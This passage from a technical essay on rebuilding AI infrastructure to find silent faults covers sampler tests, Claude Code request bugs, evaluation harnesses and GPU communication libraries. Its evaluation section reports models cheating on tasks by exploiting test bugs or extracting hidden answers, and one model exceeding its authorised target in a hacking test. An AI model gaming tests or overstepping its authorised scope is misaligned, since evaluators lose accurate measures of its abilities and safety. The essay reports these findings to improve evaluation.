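4. **Random choice.** The engine draws 100,000 tokens from fixed scores. A token with a probability of 0.2 should appear about 20,000 times, with a standard deviation of 126. If a fault drops it in 5% of draws, about 1,000 appearances will be missing, which is easy to see.

The laboratory can then run the same tests on its production engine as a boundary check. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so it could also compare the results across all three. To test the router, the laboratory need only send marked requests of different lengths and record where each one goes.

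### Faults in the code around the model

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another series of complaints, this time about Claude Code, to three changes in the product's code. This code decides what to send to the model and with which settings. The inference engine was working normally, and outside developers who called the model directly were unaffected.

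On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. Users preferred better answers, so it reversed the decision on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem, but a wider set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

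Neither of these changes was a coding error, so a rebuild from the same specification would have reproduced both.

The remaining change, on 26 March, did contain a bug. When a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete all but the latest piece of reasoning once, to save time. Instead, it did so again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also changed the beginning of each request, so the service could no longer reuse its cached work. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

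The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

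Outsiders could see that something had changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had moved from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but it matches the symptoms.

Claude Code lies outside the stack, because the stack ends with a served model. It also changes constantly, and most of it has little to do with the model's behaviour. People have no good reason to rebuild its menus and windows.

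The code that assembles each request is a better candidate. It has a clear input (the conversation and settings) and a clear output (the exact text and options the model receives). A fault there can be silent, and its effect on the model resembles that of Hugging Face's missing system messages, but during use instead of training. If a laboratory puts safety instructions in its system prompt, this code also determines whether the model receives them.

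This part should therefore count as an extension of the inference layer, and people should rebuild it with the small engine. The examiners can compare the two versions on a few dozen recorded conversations without running the model. At least one conversation must include a pause of more than an hour, followed by several more turns. A simulated clock can provide the pause. Comparing only the first request after the pause would have missed Anthropic's bug, because the deletion in that request was intentional.

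## One model, two scores: the evaluation harness

The code that assembles a model's requests can also affect the model's test score. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation used two different evaluation harnesses to test it on the same benchmark and published scores of 62.7% and 99.9%.

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small puzzle games. The model sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and chooses one action at a time (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones, so a model that loses track of what it has learned will do badly.

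### What differed between the two runs

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation grows long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each reasoning setting:

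| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores come from different reasoning settings, but that hardly matters, because the gap is at least 35 points whenever the settings match. Astra scored far higher on the adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the last column may be due to chance.

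OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history had room for only 42 grids, while a recording of one of Astra's games runs past frame 700. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

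### How ARC Prize and OpenAI read the scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI defends the higher score by arguing that it trains its models with these features and uses them in its products, so a test without them is a poor measure of real use.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and believes that a future AGI should succeed under the Standard conditions. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

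Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's results table was misleading. It put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which both came from the Standard harness, and mentioned Astra's different settings only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison with Sol without mentioning the different settings. Astra still scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

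Testers need to limit how much a harness may help. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. An earlier test shows why he rules out custom harnesses. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports.

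### Five parts of a harness

An evaluation harness has five main parts, and a fault in any of them can change the score.

| Part | What it does | In ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Supplies the problems | 25 public games and 110 that ARC Prize keeps back |
| Environment | Gives the model somewhere to act | A game engine that returns a new grid after each action |
| Context handling | Controls what the model can see of earlier steps | Notes, or saved reasoning and compaction |
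| Grader | Determines whether an attempt succeeded | A check that the level has reached its winning state |
| Scoring rule | Turns the results into one number | A comparison with the number of actions people needed |

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule has a large effect on a model's score. If people typically need h actions for a level and the model needs a larger number, a, the model gets (h/a)² of the credit. In an example from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. *Schema* (2026) adds that later levels count for more. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

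A small coding mistake could therefore lower a score considerably. ARC Prize's harness prompts the model again when it replies in an invalid format, and the rules do not count these retries as actions. Suppose a level takes people 20 actions, and the model also takes 20 but needs five retries. The correct score is 100%. If the harness counted the retries, the score would be (20/25)², or 64%.

Test environments can also be faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped one coding benchmark because some models had copied the solutions from the projects' saved histories. AI companies also disclosed in 2026 that they had misconfigured some test environments, a mistake that can put computers outside the test at risk.

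### Graders that reject correct answers

That coding benchmark was SWE-bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified. Both use real changes to software projects. The model receives a problem description and the code from before people fixed it. It writes a change, and the grader runs tests the model has not seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%).

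In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. A programmer who fixed the problem correctly but chose another name would fail. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three. A model that solved every sound problem but failed the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

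Some models passed flawed problems anyway because their training data included the answers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled the name of a required setting from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, yet the best model passed 80.3% of the full set. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task because some tests accept incomplete fixes, and because it may guess or remember what an unfair test requires.

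AI agents and human engineers both reviewed the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 249. They disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Nobody knows the correct number, so this doesn't prove that the engineers are better reviewers. But a laboratory that relied only on agents would have had no sign that it might be missing half of the weak tests.

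Human review is not enough either. Three experts checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, but they judged the descriptions and tests only by reading them. The remaining flaws were easier to find in the later audit, which could also examine what happened when a strong model tried the problems.

### How cheating changes the score

The scoring rule can change a model's result even when everyone agrees about what happened in each run. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids, such as extracting hidden code that gives the expected answer.

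Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It passes five honestly, passes two by cheating and fails three. There are three ways to count this:

| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Success rate | Time horizon in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 5/10 | 50% | 8 hours |
| Discard the run | 5/8 | 62.5% | 19 hours |
| Count it as success | 7/10 | 70% | 32 hours |

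The last column assumes the success rate falls by 10 points each time task length doubles. A rate of 70% at eight hours then becomes 60% at 16 hours and 50% at 32, so how two disputed runs out of ten are scored is enough to quadruple the horizon.

Each way of scoring the two runs assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes it would have failed both, and counting them as successes assumes it would have passed both. Discarding them in effect assumes it would have passed at the same rate as in the other eight, which could be far too generous if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard.

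METR's real results varied even more. Its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours but left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

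The standard rule also depends on catching the cheating. If the detector in the example missed one of the two dishonest passes, the success rate under that rule would be 60% instead of 50%. METR thinks the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so other parts of the harness influence the result too.

### Release decisions depend on it

A harness can be fairly small. *Position* (2026), a paper about how quickly evaluation scores go out of date, describes a harness of 3,700 lines, less than half the length of nanochat. Most of the code is ordinary programming, such as loading tasks and recording answers. But companies use the results to judge whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI says its evaluations inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

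Suppose a company requires extra safeguards when a model completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. In the ten-run example, the model would stay below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and cross it under either of the other rules. Counting cheating as failure is fair for a public ranking, but it is the least cautious choice for a safety threshold, because a model that reaches a dangerous result by breaking the rules has still reached it. The company should calculate all three figures and explain which one it used.

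The choice between ARC Prize's two harnesses raises a similar problem. A company that wants to know how dangerous a model could become when skilled people use it needs a harness that brings out the model's full ability, even if this makes comparisons with older models harder.

METR used its time horizons, the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to judge that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Looking beyond the time horizons was sensible, but it meant the judgement depended partly on tests that OpenAI had run itself. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

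Safety tests can fail because of equally simple mistakes. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking skills without the safeguards it uses for customers. If someone had accidentally left those safeguards on, the model might have refused the tasks, and the grader would have recorded the refusals as a lack of skill.

A perfect safety score needs particular care because a grader that never records violations would also produce one. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases. The same test gave 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the grader can detect at least some violations. Every safety evaluation needs a check like this, using recorded runs in which the model is known to have misbehaved.

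Laboratories also use evaluations to find faults in other layers. Hugging Face did this with SmolLM3, but Anthropic's evaluations missed faults in its serving layer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* and warn that a fault in the harness may appear only as a small change in the score. Just 13 of the 57 measured the uncertainty of their scores, and five could warn users when scores fell between runs.

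### Do harnesses change too fast to rebuild?

Some evidence suggests that a rebuild would soon be out of date. The 3,700-line harness changed its output format 13 times in five weeks. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, and OpenAI abandoned two coding benchmarks within a year. Scores can even change on launch day. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found five altered figures, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

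But many problems with harnesses come from their connections to other software. Zhao and colleagues classified 16,560 problems reported by users and developers. The largest group, 41.4%, concerned the stage where a harness loads models, data and graders, often because an outside service or dataset had changed. Scoring errors made up only 8.3% of the problems, but a rebuild test should concentrate on them because they can go unnoticed.

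Grading and scoring change much less. Engineers can rebuild that part from a dated specification and a frozen set of recorded runs, without connecting to a live model. If the output format changes a week later, somebody has to update the code that reads the recordings, but the correct grades stay the same. Such updates can also introduce mistakes like one in the 3,700-line harness, where a default value in code written in one language hid the verdict calculated by code in another.

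Context handling is harder to keep up to date. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, already has an experimental alternative to repeated compaction, in which Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier conversation. Rebuilding each new version would make little sense. People could instead write a simple version that saves notes and drops old messages, then run a boundary check on the real one. For example, they could give the model a fact at step 1 that it needs at step 60, and record exactly what the harness sends at every step.

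### What people should rebuild

For coding tasks, the usual checks on a grader are that the original fix passes and the unchanged program fails. The test that required the name get_annotation would satisfy both. The examiners should therefore also check that a correct solution by someone who has not seen the tests passes and that a deliberately incomplete one fails.

Next, the engineers can run their grader and the laboratory's existing one on the same recordings to see where the scores differ. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compared how four programs that run SWE-bench would handle a test that timed out. One would count a failure, another might retry and count a pass, and two would leave the task out of the total. In a mathematics benchmark, three programs could treat the answers ½ and 0.5 differently. The recordings should include such cases, along with empty replies and known cheating.

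As with the data filter, the engineers should compare individual decisions and not just totals. They should also calculate the final score by hand for a few small sets, including one like the ten-run example.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, did something similar with SWE-bench Pro. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, describes how CAIS set up its own evaluation using Harbor, an existing framework, and reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4, fixing several problems in Harbor along the way. Matching OpenAI's results helped check the set-up, but it could not reveal the broken tasks because both organisations used the same benchmark.

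A laboratory should therefore have people rebuild the grader, the scoring rule and a simple form of context handling. It can keep the task set frozen and review its quality separately. People should also run a boundary check on the environment to confirm that it blocks outside connections, contains no saved solutions and starts each run in the same state.

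## Replacing vendor libraries: DeepSeek, Meta and tinygrad

Every rebuilt layer still runs on a chip maker's software. The small inference engine calls PyTorch, the tensor-parallel block calls NCCL, and a Triton kernel needs Nvidia's tools before a GPU can run it. Most laboratories keep this software, but three groups have replaced parts of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote its own code for exchanging data between GPUs. Meta replaced much of NCCL for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Tinygrad, a small open-source framework, runs AMD's GPUs without AMD's usual driver.

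### What lies under PyTorch

On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch depends on these parts:

| Part | What it does | Has Nvidia published the source? |
|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | Multiplies matrices | No |
| cuDNN | Runs common neural-network operations, such as attention | Not for its core |
| NCCL | Carries out collective operations | Yes |
| CUDA runtime | Reserves GPU memory and starts kernels | No |
| PTX | A low-level language for GPU programs | It is a language, and its manual is public |
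| ptxas | Translates PTX into the machine code of a particular chip | No |
| Driver | Connects programs and the operating system to the GPU | Only for the part inside the Linux kernel |
| Firmware | Runs on small control processors in the GPU itself | No |

An engineer can avoid some of Nvidia's compilers by using LLVM, an open-source compiler project, to turn a program into PTX. But the GPU cannot run PTX directly, so ptxas or its equivalent in the driver still has to translate it.

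Nvidia's *NCCL* is a public repository with the library's source code and build instructions, although people often describe NCCL as closed. Building it requires CUDA, which is closed. The library's history may explain the confusion. *Optimized Broadcast for Deep Learning Workloads on Dense-GPU InfiniBand Clusters* (2017) reports that the latest open version at the time was 1.3, which worked only within one machine. Nvidia released version 2 later that year without its source, which it published in 2018. ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of software licences, includes an old NCCL licence that prohibited reverse engineering. Nvidia also has a separate proprietary licence for NCCL that prohibits distributing a modified version under the same name.

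Developers outside Nvidia change NCCL's code. AMD based its own library, RCCL, on it. Debian's copy of RCCL's licence, *LICENSE.txt*, includes Nvidia's copyright line and lets people modify and redistribute the source. Nvidia's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* credits an Amazon team with a new network feature and adds a field that makes customised versions easier to integrate.

The terms for CUDA are much stricter. Nvidia's *EULA* (2025) covers the toolkit, including cuBLAS and ptxas, and the display driver. Users may modify the sample code, but they may not reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any portion of the toolkit. They also may not do the same to the output of Nvidia's tools to run it on another company's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that this second ban had been in the online terms since 2021 before Nvidia added it to the installed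 software's terms.

Neither ban mentions writing a replacement from public documentation, which is how a rebuild test works. But a laboratory would need legal advice before its engineers disassembled cuBLAS to see how it multiplies matrices.

Under the licence, Nvidia supplies the software "as is" and limits its total liability to $10. It has not tested or certified the software for systems whose failure could threaten lives or cause catastrophic damage. It may also end the licence if it decides to stop providing the software in a country, and the user must then stop using it and destroy all copies. A laboratory that takes CUDA as given therefore risks losing the right to use it, as well as encountering faults.

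### Ring all-reduce

Data-parallel training combines gradients with all-reduce, an operation in which every GPU starts with its own list of numbers and ends up with the sum of all the lists.

One GPU could collect the lists from all the others, add them up and send back the result. With four GPUs and 1 GB each, that GPU would receive 3 GB and send 3 GB. With 1,000 GPUs, it would receive 999 GB and send 999 GB while the others mostly waited.

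Ring all-reduce shares the work evenly. The GPUs form a circle, as Hu, Shen and colleagues describe in *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), and each sends only to the next. They cut the list into as many pieces as there are GPUs, and each piece starts its journey at a different GPU. In this example, each piece is a single number:

| Step | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1; 2; 3; 4 | 10; 20; 30; 40 | 100; 200; 300; 400 | 1,000; 2,000; 3,000; 4,000 |
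| 1 | 4,004 | 11 | 220 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 3,303 | 4,044 | 111 | 2,220 |
| 3 | 2,222 | 3,333 | 4,444 | 1,111 |

In step 1, GPU 0 sends its first number, 1, to GPU 1, which adds its own 10 to get 11. In step 2, GPU 1 sends the 11 to GPU 2, which adds 100. After step 3, every GPU has one finished sum. The GPUs then pass the finished sums round the circle for three more steps, without adding, until every GPU has all four.

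With N GPUs and S gigabytes on each, a GPU sends N − 1 pieces while the sums are growing and another N − 1 while the finished sums go round. Each piece has a size of S/N, so

data sent by each GPU = 2(N − 1)/N × S

For four GPUs with 1 GB each, that is 2 × 3/4 × 1 GB, or 1.5 GB. For 1,000 GPUs it is 1.998 GB, and it stays below 2 GB for any number of GPUs.

The number of steps in a ring all-reduce grows with the number of GPUs, and a single ring of 100,000 GPUs would need 199,998 steps. Hu and colleagues put the delay of NCCL's standard protocol at about 6 microseconds per step, so the delays alone would total about 1.2 seconds for each all-reduce. NCCL can also arrange the GPUs in trees, where the number of steps grows much more slowly.

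The numbers in the example are good test inputs. If every GPU held a 1, the correct total would be 4, but a program that counted GPU 0 twice and left out GPU 3 would get 4 as well. With 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the same mistake gives 112 instead of 1,111.

Rounding needs a separate test, because the order of additions depends on a number's position in the list. If the four GPUs hold 256, 1, 1 and 0 at every position in BF16, a sum that starts at GPU 0 is 256, and one that starts at GPU 1 is 258. An examiner who demanded identical sums would fail a correct program. It is better to check the logic with whole numbers in a 32-bit format, where these sums are exact, and then check 16-bit sums with a tolerance.

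### What people can learn from NCCL's source

NCCL is hard to understand even though its source code is public. Hu and colleagues call its internal design "largely opaque", and users often ask on its GitHub page how it works. The paper explaining it has nine authors, three of whom worked at Nvidia.

A large part of the difficulty is that NCCL contains several ways to do the same job. It has three protocols for telling a GPU that new data has arrived:

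| Protocol | Signal that the data is ready | Share of the link's top speed | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A memory fence after each large chunk | Nearly all | About 6 microseconds |
| LL | A 4-byte flag with every 4 bytes of data | 25% to 50% | About 1 microsecond |
| LL128 | An 8-byte flag with every 120 bytes of data | About 95% | About 2 microseconds |

A memory fence is an instruction that makes earlier writes visible before later ones. It is safe but slow. LL avoids the fence, but half of what it sends is flags, so data can never use more than half of the link's bandwidth.

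LL128 wastes little space but works only if the hardware writes all 128 bytes at once. If a connection split the write, the flag could arrive before some of the data, and the receiving GPU would read old values without reporting an error. NCCL therefore turns LL128 off on systems that do not guarantee such writes.

NCCL chooses the algorithm and protocol at run time, based on the amount of data, the type of GPU and the connections between GPUs. A boundary check with one list length may therefore test only one of several programs. The example in Nvidia's instructions for its own tests covers 26 sizes, doubling from 8 bytes to 256 MB. Engineers should add lengths that do not divide evenly among the GPUs, and repeat the check with each protocol, which they can select through a setting.

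Hu and colleagues analysed NCCL 2.19.1 and left out the algorithms that rely on special network switches. They expect the core design to last, and the ring algorithm should remain in use for many releases. But Nvidia has since added new algorithms and ways to move data, so a specification for rebuilding all of NCCL would go out of date quickly.

### DeepSeek: custom PTX for a mixture of experts

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its blocks contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. The experts are spread across GPUs, so any GPU may have to send tokens to any other, in amounts that depend on the text.

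NCCL was not designed for this. According to Hu and colleagues, its building blocks work best when each GPU exchanges data with a few fixed partners. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts DeepSeek-V3's ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so without a better method the GPUs could have spent half their time exchanging data.

DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Links inside a machine were about 3.2 times as fast as links between machines. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote their own kernels to send tokens out and collect the results. The kernels send one copy of a token to each machine that needs it, and the receiving GPU forwards it to the experts there over the faster links. One token is about 7 KB in an 8-bit format. Sending it to eight experts on four machines this way puts about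 29 KB on the slower network, compared with 57 KB if each expert were sent a separate copy.

The kernels needed only 20 of the H800's 132 processing units. Custom PTX instructions reduced the kernels' use of a shared cache, so the kernels interfered less with calculations on the other units. DeepSeek could hide nearly all of the waiting time by overlapping the exchange with computation.

The company published a version of this code as *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). According to its notes, the developers used a PTX instruction intended for data that never changes to read data that other processors keep changing. This is risky because PTX's rules do not define the result. A common form of the instruction was fast but sometimes returned wrong or outdated values. Adding an option that keeps the data out of one cache made the results correct in tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the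 generation of the H100 and H800. The developers offered a guess about why this worked and provided a switch to turn the trick off on other chips.

Testing was the only evidence that this instruction was safe, and a later chip or version of ptxas could make it unsafe without any change to DeepEP's code. Anyone who relies on such a trick has to repeat the tests for every new chip and CUDA version.

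PTX is hard to write even without tricks. Thousands of GPU threads read and write the same memory, and a missing fence can make the result depend on which thread reaches the memory first. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) reports that a few unnecessarily strict fences reduced one program's speed by more than 10%, so adding fences everywhere is not a solution.

Code this close to the hardware also needs maintenance. Nebius, a cloud company, tells users of DeepEP 2.1.0 to change a line in its PTX file before using it with CUDA 13. In *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP*, the AI company Nous Research describes trying to add DeepEP to another training framework, a task that "looked simple on paper" until the kernels for GPUs within a machine scaled poorly.

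DeepSeek never replaced all of Nvidia's communication software. The first public version of DeepEP used NVSHMEM, an Nvidia library that lets a running kernel send data itself. NVSHMEM is also hard to learn. Ma, Shen and colleagues found in *Demystifying NVSHMEM* that knowledge of its design was scattered across documentation, source code and users' experience.

The second version of *DeepEP* moved to a newer NCCL feature that does a similar job. For training like DeepSeek-V3's, it needs four to six processing units instead of 24 and is at least as fast. The setting for the risky instruction now applies only to older functions. DeepSeek had bypassed NCCL when it lacked a needed feature, and moved much of the work back once Nvidia had added it.

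### The missing digits in 8-bit multiplication

DeepSeek also found that the chip itself limited precision. When a GPU multiplies two matrices, it adds up thousands of products for each number in the result. Engineers usually want that running total in a 32-bit format, even if the inputs have only eight bits, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* found that the H800 GPU kept only about 14 bits of it.

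With 14 significant binary digits, 16,384 + 1 is still 16,384, so a program that added 1 to a total 20,000 times would end at 16,384. In DeepSeek's preliminary test with random matrices and 4,096 products per result, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. The engineers fixed this by moving the partial sums into full 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

A differential test with long sums exposes the problem, and examiners can run one without the library's source. Tests on small matrices might pass, so examiners should use sums as long as those in the real model. Writing a kernel in PTX would not by itself have exposed the problem, because a hand-written kernel uses the same multiplication instruction.

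### Meta: a new transport for 100,000 GPUs

Meta's engineers started with NCCL when they prepared to train Llama 4. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with it. NCCL ran its collective operations mostly in GPU kernels, which took processing units away from training, and it copied data into an intermediate buffer before sending it.

Meta wrote NCCLX, a modified framework with its own transport layer, CTran. In CTran, the CPU runs the algorithm and has the network card read the data directly from the tensor's memory. A small kernel on the GPU holds the operation's place in the queue, so later calculations still wait for the data.

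Direct transfer makes memory management harder, because the program must not reuse a tensor's memory before the card has finished reading it. Meta therefore had to coordinate CTran with PyTorch's memory management. An examiner could test whether a library waits for the card by filling the tensor with NaN as soon as the library reports that the transfer is complete. If any NaN reaches the receiving GPU, the library reported completion too early.

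Distance also made communication harder. Meta's cluster covered several buildings, and a message to a GPU in another building took about 30 times as long as one within the same rack. NCCLX therefore has to send enough data at once to keep the long links busy, but not so much that it congests the network. NCCLX also includes tools for finding broken hardware and an all-reduce that tolerates failures, for the kind of training that Salpekar and colleagues described.

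NCCLX shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12% compared with NCCL. A 12% reduction would shorten a 54-day run by about six days. NCCLX also started jobs on 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times as fast and reduced the delay when Llama 4 generated text for users by 15% to 80%, depending on how Meta divided the model among GPUs. These are Meta's own measurements, but the company has published the code, so others can check at least the smaller cases.

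The paper has 38 authors, which suggests a large effort, but Meta still kept NCCL inside the new framework. For standard operations, a setting selects either the original NCCL code or CTran. Engineers can run the same all-reduce both ways and compare the sums, which gives Meta a convenient differential test. Both versions still run on Nvidia's GPUs and depend on CUDA and the driver.

Meta also designs its own AI chips, where it cannot simply install Nvidia's library. *HCCL* (2026) describes the collective library it wrote for them.

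### tinygrad: an AMD GPU without AMD's driver

Tinygrad comes from tiny corp, George Hotz's start-up. T0@st reported in *Dr. Lisa Su Responds to TinyBox's Radeon RX 7900 XTX GPU Firmware* that in 2024 the company was building an AI computer around six Radeon RX 7900 XTX cards and had trouble with their firmware. AMD sells these cards mainly for gaming. Tiny corp asked for "an open and reproducible build process for the driver and firmware", according to TechPowerUp. Hotz said that AMD had been friendly but that his team could not fix the software without access to it.

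The team later wrote its own driver, which tinygrad's *AM Driver* describes as running inside an ordinary program with AMD's kernel driver unloaded. The driver starts the GPU, sets up the tables that translate memory addresses, and places work directly in a hardware queue without using MES, AMD's usual scheduler for those queues.

Tinygrad's driver can be simple because it does much less than AMD's. It uses one queue for calculations and one for copying data, and it targets two generations of graphics cards. Starting the GPU is still complicated. The driver has to set up everything if the card is new or if AMD's driver used it last. If tinygrad's driver used it last, some parts are already set up, which the driver detects from a marker it left in one of the GPU's registers.

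Tinygrad's experience shows that a small company can replace a driver, at least for a narrow purpose. It is much weaker evidence that a laboratory could do so for thousands of data-centre GPUs. Tinygrad's driver also still loads AMD's firmware, even though the original dispute was partly about wanting to rebuild that firmware.

### Four places to stop

A laboratory could draw the vendor boundary at any of four levels. The costs below are rough estimates for a small, experienced team.

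| Boundary | What people write | Cost | What a failed rebuild reveals | What they still cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework interface, such as PyTorch | Model code, optimizer, grader | Days | Gaps in people's understanding of the model and its training | How PyTorch computes gradients and chooses kernels |
| Library interface, such as NCCL | Parallel layers, a simple all-reduce, tests of the libraries | One to three weeks | Gaps in their understanding of how GPUs share work | Which algorithm a closed library uses, and where it rounds |
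| PTX | Kernels and data transfers, instruction by instruction | Months | Gaps in their understanding of memory order and number formats | What ptxas does to the instructions |
| Driver | GPU start-up, memory tables and queues | Many months, for one type of chip | Whether they could run the chip without the supplier's driver | What the firmware and the chip do |

The last column is never empty, because even a team that built all its ordinary software up from a tiny, hand-checked seed would have to accept the GPU's firmware and circuits.

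The best reason to rebuild only the layers above the vendor libraries is that most of the known silent faults were in those layers. A perfect rewrite of NCCL would not have fixed Hugging Face's shared seed, the wrongly averaged loss, Anthropic's misrouted requests or OpenAI's broken graders. The compiler bug that dropped Claude's most likely tokens was in a supplier's software, but a test of the sampler's output could have caught it. Working on PTX would also take months from engineers who are among the few able to find faults higher up.

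One reason to test the layers below PyTorch is that Nvidia can withdraw its software from a country. A company that has never studied those layers would not know how to start replacing it. Large laboratories may also have no ordinary vendor library to fall back on. A system like NCCLX mixes Nvidia's code with the laboratory's own, and few outsiders have a cluster large enough to expose its faults. When 100,000 GPUs stop in the middle of an all-reduce, somebody has to understand the whole exchange. People could lose this skill too, because agents can also write such code, as VibeTensor's all-reduce plugin shows.

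But rewriting CUDA would be poor preparation for losing Nvidia, because the firmware, repairs and next generation of chips also come from Nvidia. Having people run their rebuilt layers on another company's GPUs would be more useful. If the tensor-parallel block passes its tests on four AMD GPUs with RCCL, the laboratory will know that its people can move at least that part off Nvidia. If it fails, they will learn which of their assumptions held only for Nvidia.

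The library interface is therefore the best boundary for most laboratories. Engineers can accept cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL as given, run boundary checks on them, and write one ring all-reduce from simple send and receive calls, which takes a few dozen lines on four GPUs. Examiners can confirm that each GPU sends 1.5 GB for every gigabyte of data. If an engineer makes every GPU wait to receive before it sends, the program will hang and the examiners will see the mistake at once.

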